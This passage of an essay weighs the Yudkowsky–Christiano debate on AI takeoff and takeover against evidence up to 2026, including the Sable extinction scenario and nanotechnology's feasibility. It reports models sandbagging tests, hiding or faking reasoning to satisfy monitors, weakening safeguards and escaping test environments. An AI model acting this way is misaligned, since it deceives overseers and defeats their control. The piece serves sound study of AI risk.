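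In reply, Christiano asked why AI would overtake human researchers only when it could double its ability in ten seconds. He expected this to happen much earlier, while a doubling still took something like a year. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure the speed of AI progress well enough for such doubling times to mean much, and asked when exactly human intelligence had been as fast as evolution. Christiano suggested tracking how quickly the computing power needed for a given task falls. Yudkowsky thought this would be interesting to measure, but perhaps not relevant to anything important.

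Christiano described one situation in which he would expect a fast takeoff. If people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day that changed, he thought a sudden jump was very likely. A years-long ban on such use could have this effect when it lapsed.

Yudkowsky's timing was less extreme than "3 seconds" suggests. He and Tallinn distinguished a "slide", in which AI becomes steadily stranger and more capable, from the "fall" that follows once it can reach superintelligence on its own. Yudkowsky did not expect the fall to take years, but he could accept a slide of months or even a couple of years. He also allowed that "weird half-able AGIs" might affect the world for an extended period. A two-year slide would be within the one to five years of rapid change that Christiano described to Filan that December. So Yudkowsky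 and Christiano disagree partly about how much people and institutions could get done in those two years.

The order of events mattered less to Yudkowsky than to Christiano. He could imagine somebody using precursor technology to build a superhuman translator and making a lot of money from it for six months. "SO WHAT", he wrote. "EVERYONE STILL DIES." His conclusion requires only that people fail to solve alignment in the time weaker systems give them, so it can hold even if those systems change some things.

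### The scenario in the 2025 book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives a newer account of how a takeover might happen. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares think it is hard to predict what AI will be able to do in the coming decades, but easy to predict that people will lose control of superhuman AI by default. They then tell one story of how this could happen, in a part of the book titled "One Extinction Scenario" (SuperSummary's study guide, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). In the story, which is set in the near future, a company called Galvanic finishes training an advanced reasoning model named Sable.

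The video makers AI in Context adapted the story and listed their changes in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book, Galvanic sets Sable to work on a large collection of mathematics problems, and the story later includes a global pandemic in several waves. Sable also reasons in raw numbers instead of words. AI in Context explain that the most powerful current models can't do this but plausibly could within a few years. This ability would make it much harder for a company to notice that its AI was hiding something, which brings the story close to Yudkowsky's 2021 argument about concealment.

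A pandemic does not require machines built atom by atom, so if one can weaken humanity enough for an AI to take control, the takeover does not depend on nanotechnology, whatever the AI builds afterwards. In this respect the Sable story fits Christiano's prediction about "more boring ways" better than the scenario in "AGI Ruin" does. But the story is set in the near future and centres on one company's new model, with no long period of AI-driven growth and research before it. According to a review in Lawfare, what happens before the first superhuman AI is one of three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares do not settle, although they published extensive online answers to objections alongside the book.

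## The points on which they part and the evidence since 2022

By December 2026 AI had solved some famous problems in mathematics and was doing a growing share of AI research, while the world economy was growing about as fast as before. Christiano's argument depends on weaker AIs having large effects before any AI can take over, and the progress in mathematics and AI research gives it some support. Yudkowsky expected regulation to hold useful AI back, with growth near 5% a year until AI took over, and the lack of faster economic growth gives his view some support.

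### Faster research and ordinary growth

Mathematics has changed the most. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of the company's model Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out, had gone unproven for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model also helped produce hundreds of other proofs.

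This is close to what Christiano predicted, since AI has greatly advanced a field of human research and no AI has taken over. But a defence against an unfamiliar weapon would depend on chemistry, biology and engineering. Unlike mathematics, these fields require running experiments and building things, so success in mathematics is weak evidence about them.

AI research is also speeding up. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much work the company's researchers can hand over to AI agents, which are models that carry out long computer tasks by themselves. In October 2026, agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The success rate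 was 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI cautioned that the rise may partly reflect changes in which tasks researchers give to agents.

OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power. If a team's output is proportional to its size, the headcount answer implies that six people with agents produce about as much as ten without, so agents raise each person's output by roughly two thirds. Christiano estimates one to five years of rapid change, starting when AI doubles human productivity. By this rough measure, based on researchers' impressions, OpenAI's research staff may be approaching that point, well ahead of most other workers.

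World output is still growing by around 3% a year, far below the roughly 19% that Christiano's test for slow takeoff requires. With world output at roughly $120 trillion, the difference is about $19 trillion in the first year, or about as much as China's economy produces.

This evidence does little to show which of them is right. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay low, but Christiano also expected this to last until AI could replace workers across much of the economy. AI can't yet do that, because agents still need help with most tasks longer than two hours. The evidence from mathematics slightly favours Christiano, but Yudkowsky's argument about institutions never applied to mathematics, since proofs can be published without a regulator's approval. His argument implies a long gap between AI's discoveries and their effects on people's lives, and there is such a gap now.

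### Hidden abilities and withheld models

Christiano argued that training pushes AI systems to show what they can do, while Yudkowsky expected a dangerous AI to hide and wait. Researchers have since caught models deliberately doing badly on tests. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, reported that OpenAI's o3 had learned from test material that it might not be deployed if it scored too well in chemistry, and then planned to get some questions wrong. Extra training made various kinds of covert behaviour about thirty times rarer in the researchers' tests. But the models had also become more likely to recognise that they were being tested, which accounted for some of the improvement.

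The experiment showed that a model can hold back when it sees a reason to. It is weaker evidence that models do so in ordinary use, because the researchers supplied the reason. It also does not contradict Christiano's argument, which is about work that developers reward in training. The greater limitation is that such a study would not detect a model that held back without leaving a trace. The researchers knew what o3 was doing partly because it had written down its plan.

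That kind of trace may be getting less reliable. Mills cited sources at the companies who said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning, or write a false version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. The unreleased models have also produced striking results in mathematics. Christiano's view allows for systems that show their skill but conceal their reasons, since training rewards the skill. But people could then have plenty of impressive precursor systems and still know very little about those systems' goals.

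Some AI misbehaviour has been quite open. Unreleased models were behind a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. EconoTimes also reported that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI, and that California was suing OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped their testing environments. Yudkowsky had thought it more likely than not that there would be a period of clumsy, visible plotting. Christiano had expected small failures that developers would notice and fix, so both can accept these incidents without changing their minds.

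People did react to the warnings. OpenAI's tally of work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, which the company linked to new hires, staff moving into safety work and the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident. This counts somewhat against Yudkowsky's expectation that warnings would lead to little useful action, although the increase doesn't show that the work has solved the problem.

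A fall in the number of incidents would be hard to interpret. Yudkowsky would suspect that the AIs had learned to wait, and Christiano has said that fixing visible failures leaves the hidden ones in place. Similarly, when OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in September, it warned that observing no failures in its own tests does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

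Developers are also holding capability back, which is different from an AI hiding it. More than two dozen sources told Mills about debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely, and some want to keep future ones for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases.

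Outsiders are therefore judging AI by weaker systems than the strongest ones that exist. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes from tests of public models that, even in these weaker systems, the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

This gap matters for Christiano's argument because precursor systems can strengthen the world only if people can use them. If the strongest models stay inside a few companies, they may speed up AI research there while hospitals, factories and security teams keep using older ones. That would be closer to Yudkowsky's story, in which one company's new system confronts a world that has barely changed, even if no AI had hidden its abilities. The mathematics suggests that the effect is only partial, since a company can publish its model's discoveries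 while keeping the model to itself.

### Free energy and the backlog of software flaws

In his fifth disagreement, Christiano argued that well-behaved AIs could reduce the danger without the single drastic act that Yudkowsky thought necessary. They could help with alignment research, demonstrate the risk convincingly, and use up opportunities that a misaligned AI could otherwise exploit.

For example, an AI that escaped into a world with no others like it could earn money from work that only it could do cheaply, rent idle computers, and break into badly defended systems. If trusted AIs had arrived first, they would already be doing the profitable work, their owners would be paying for the computers, and many of the security holes would be closed. The escaped AI would then have to compete for these resources.

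Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected in June 2022 that people will not let trusted AIs take some of the steps a hostile AI would take. For example, a hostile AI could break into a million poorly protected computers and run copies of itself on them, but a company that used its AI to do the same would be committing a crime, even if it meant to protect the machines. The law and ordinary caution would therefore leave some free energy, or unexploited opportunities, however capable the trusted AIs became.

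Software security is a good test of this because AI is already good at finding flaws, and fixing them doesn't require manufacturing anything. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives security researchers and companies access to its strongest models to find and fix flaws in important software. The project had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

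Repairs have come much more slowly. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports VulnCheck's count of the entries in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws the company finds in open-source programs. On 2 November the ledger held 5,276 flaws, excluding duplicates and withdrawn entries. Of these, 217 were marked fixed, another 4,866 had been reported to the programs' maintainers, and 193 were waiting to be reported. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) also compares the figures with those for early September. In eight weeks, Anthropic's total findings, most of them not yet in the ledger, had grown by 11,813 and the number marked fixed by 15.

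The count is probably too harsh. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked VulnCheck's numbers against Anthropic's own and pointed out that VulnCheck sells data about security flaws. Anthropic lists 629 flaws for which maintainers have published a repair, whether or not they answered the report. That is about one in eight of the 5,087 it says it has reported. The list also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. Still, in the part of the project that outsiders can see, far more flaws have been found than fixed.

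Anthropic attributes the delay to human checking. By October it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws and reviewed only about 6,000 by hand, so it began sending unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, had looked at 34 such reports by early November. He had rejected 19, rated six as minor, and had yet to assess the other nine. Cornelißen runs a much smaller scanning project that confirms every flaw before reporting it, and maintainers have repaired 80% of the 120 it has reported. Careful checking seems to get flaws repaired, but it takes people's time.

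The backlog fits Byrnes's objection well. Anthropic's model may find a security flaw in somebody else's program, but the maintainer decides whether to fix it and users decide when to install the fix. An attacker who finds the same flaw can exploit it without anyone's permission. The backlog also fits Yudkowsky's view that institutions slow down the benefits of AI more than its dangers.

The damage so far appears small, since VulnCheck knew of attacks using only two of the 442 published flaws that it credits to Anthropic. But opportunities remain that Christiano hoped trusted AIs would use up. If defenders are this slow with software, they will probably be slower where defence requires new buildings, equipment or medicines. This weakens Christiano's argument that better research also leaves the world better defended. It has less bearing on the other part of his argument, because weak defences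 would make it easier for precursor systems to take over by ordinary means.

### How hard nanotechnology would be

An AI attacking with Drexler's machines would first have to develop them. The most serious human attempt to do so was the Nanofactory Collaboration, which Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle led from the early 2000s. They planned to place atoms on diamond, assemble complex structures from them, and then run many such processes in parallel. They hoped to finish these stages by 2023 and to have commercial, self-replicating nanofactories by 2030.

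A computational physicist who reviewed the project in 2023 found that nearly all of its published work was theoretical. One study simulated a tool that places a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The atoms are chemically bonded to the tool, which has to break that bond without breaking the new one to the surface. In the simulation, the better of two designs failed four times out of five, usually by pulling the atoms away again. It succeeded every time in a later, more detailed simulation, a result the reviewer found hard to believe. Two of these tools could also fuse if they touched, which would be a serious problem with billions of them running side by side.

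Philip Moriarty's group at the University of Nottingham tried the experiments, but after ten months on diamond it had only a few blurred images of the surface. The microscope works by touch, with a tip that ideally ends in a single atom. On silicon, researchers can repair a damaged tip by pressing it into the sample. Diamond is too hard for that, so the group had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it and bring it back. The group switched to silicon and managed to flip surface atoms by mechanical force. Moriarty told the reviewer in 2023 that nobody had yet used such microscopes to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure.

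The reviewer guessed that Drexler's machines were at least 60 years away at the current pace of research, if they were possible at all. Earlier forecasts by enthusiasts had been much too optimistic; in 1999, for example, Yudkowsky expected molecular nanotechnology by 2010.

Yudkowsky replied to the review that he now mostly spoke of "covalently bonded" bacteria, because "diamondoid" led people to worry about how anyone would assemble diamond. Strong covalent bonds join the atoms along a protein chain, but much weaker attractions hold the folded chain in shape. He argued that a structure held together entirely by strong bonds could be far tougher than living tissue, even if it contained no diamond. The reviewer responded that ordinary bacteria are already full of covalent bonds, so the new phrase was not specific, and that weak attractions are useful in a machine that has to pick things up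 and release them.

This exchange leaves open how much trial and error a far more capable AI would need. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI designs proteins, orders them from a commercial laboratory and has somebody mix them, which leaves almost no room for failed attempts. The reviewer expected experiments to limit how fast the AI could proceed. An AI that relied on human technicians would have to work at their speed, and one that used an automated laboratory would first have to wait years for people to build it.

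A commenter on the review disagreed. He imagined a million superintelligences with a cooperative nation to carry out their instructions, and thought they might build the automated laboratory in a year or two. He put the chance of some very powerful self-copying technology at about 50%, but the chance of a version made of diamond-like material at only 5%, and he admitted that the numbers were guesses. His scenario is also very different from Yudkowsky's, because an AI that commands a nation has already gained enormous power by other means and is hardly working in secret.

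Laboratory work since then has given each side some evidence. Engineers at Silicon Quantum Computing, an Australian company, use a microscope tip to remove chosen hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface, and phosphorus atoms then settle into the gaps to form parts of a quantum processor. The method is very precise, but it produces patterns in silicon rather than machines that make other machines.

Biologists have moved faster. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that they had used AI to write complete genomes for a virus that infects bacteria. They tested about 300 and found 16 that worked. That is a high success rate for designing something that copies itself, and it suggests that a good model can replace much of the trial and error. But most of the designs failed, and the model had learned from a huge number of natural genomes, while no such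 collection of working examples exists for Drexler's machines.

Robots may come before nanotechnology. In "The Industrial Explosion" (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, divided the physical expansion that could follow very capable AI into three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which they thought could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, in factories that could double their number about once a year with present technology. Nanotechnology comes last, with machines that might copy themselves in days or weeks. This is a forecast based on growth rates and biological comparisons, so it can't confirm Christiano's view. But if the order is right, an AI would control large robot industries, and probably robot armies, before it could build Drexler's machines.

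Christiano's conclusion becomes stronger the harder nanotechnology is to develop. Years of experiments would give weaker AI systems more time to take over or to change the world, and a large laboratory programme would be difficult to hide. Even the commenter who thought nanotechnology feasible said that superintelligences would probably have better ways to take over if developing it took them ten years or more.

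Christiano's argument requires only that nanotechnology be harder than other means of takeover, not that it be hard in this absolute sense. The discovery of a short route from protein design to self-copying weapons would weaken the argument most, if an AI could follow that route with a few mail-order experiments while it was still too weak to run an economy or an army.
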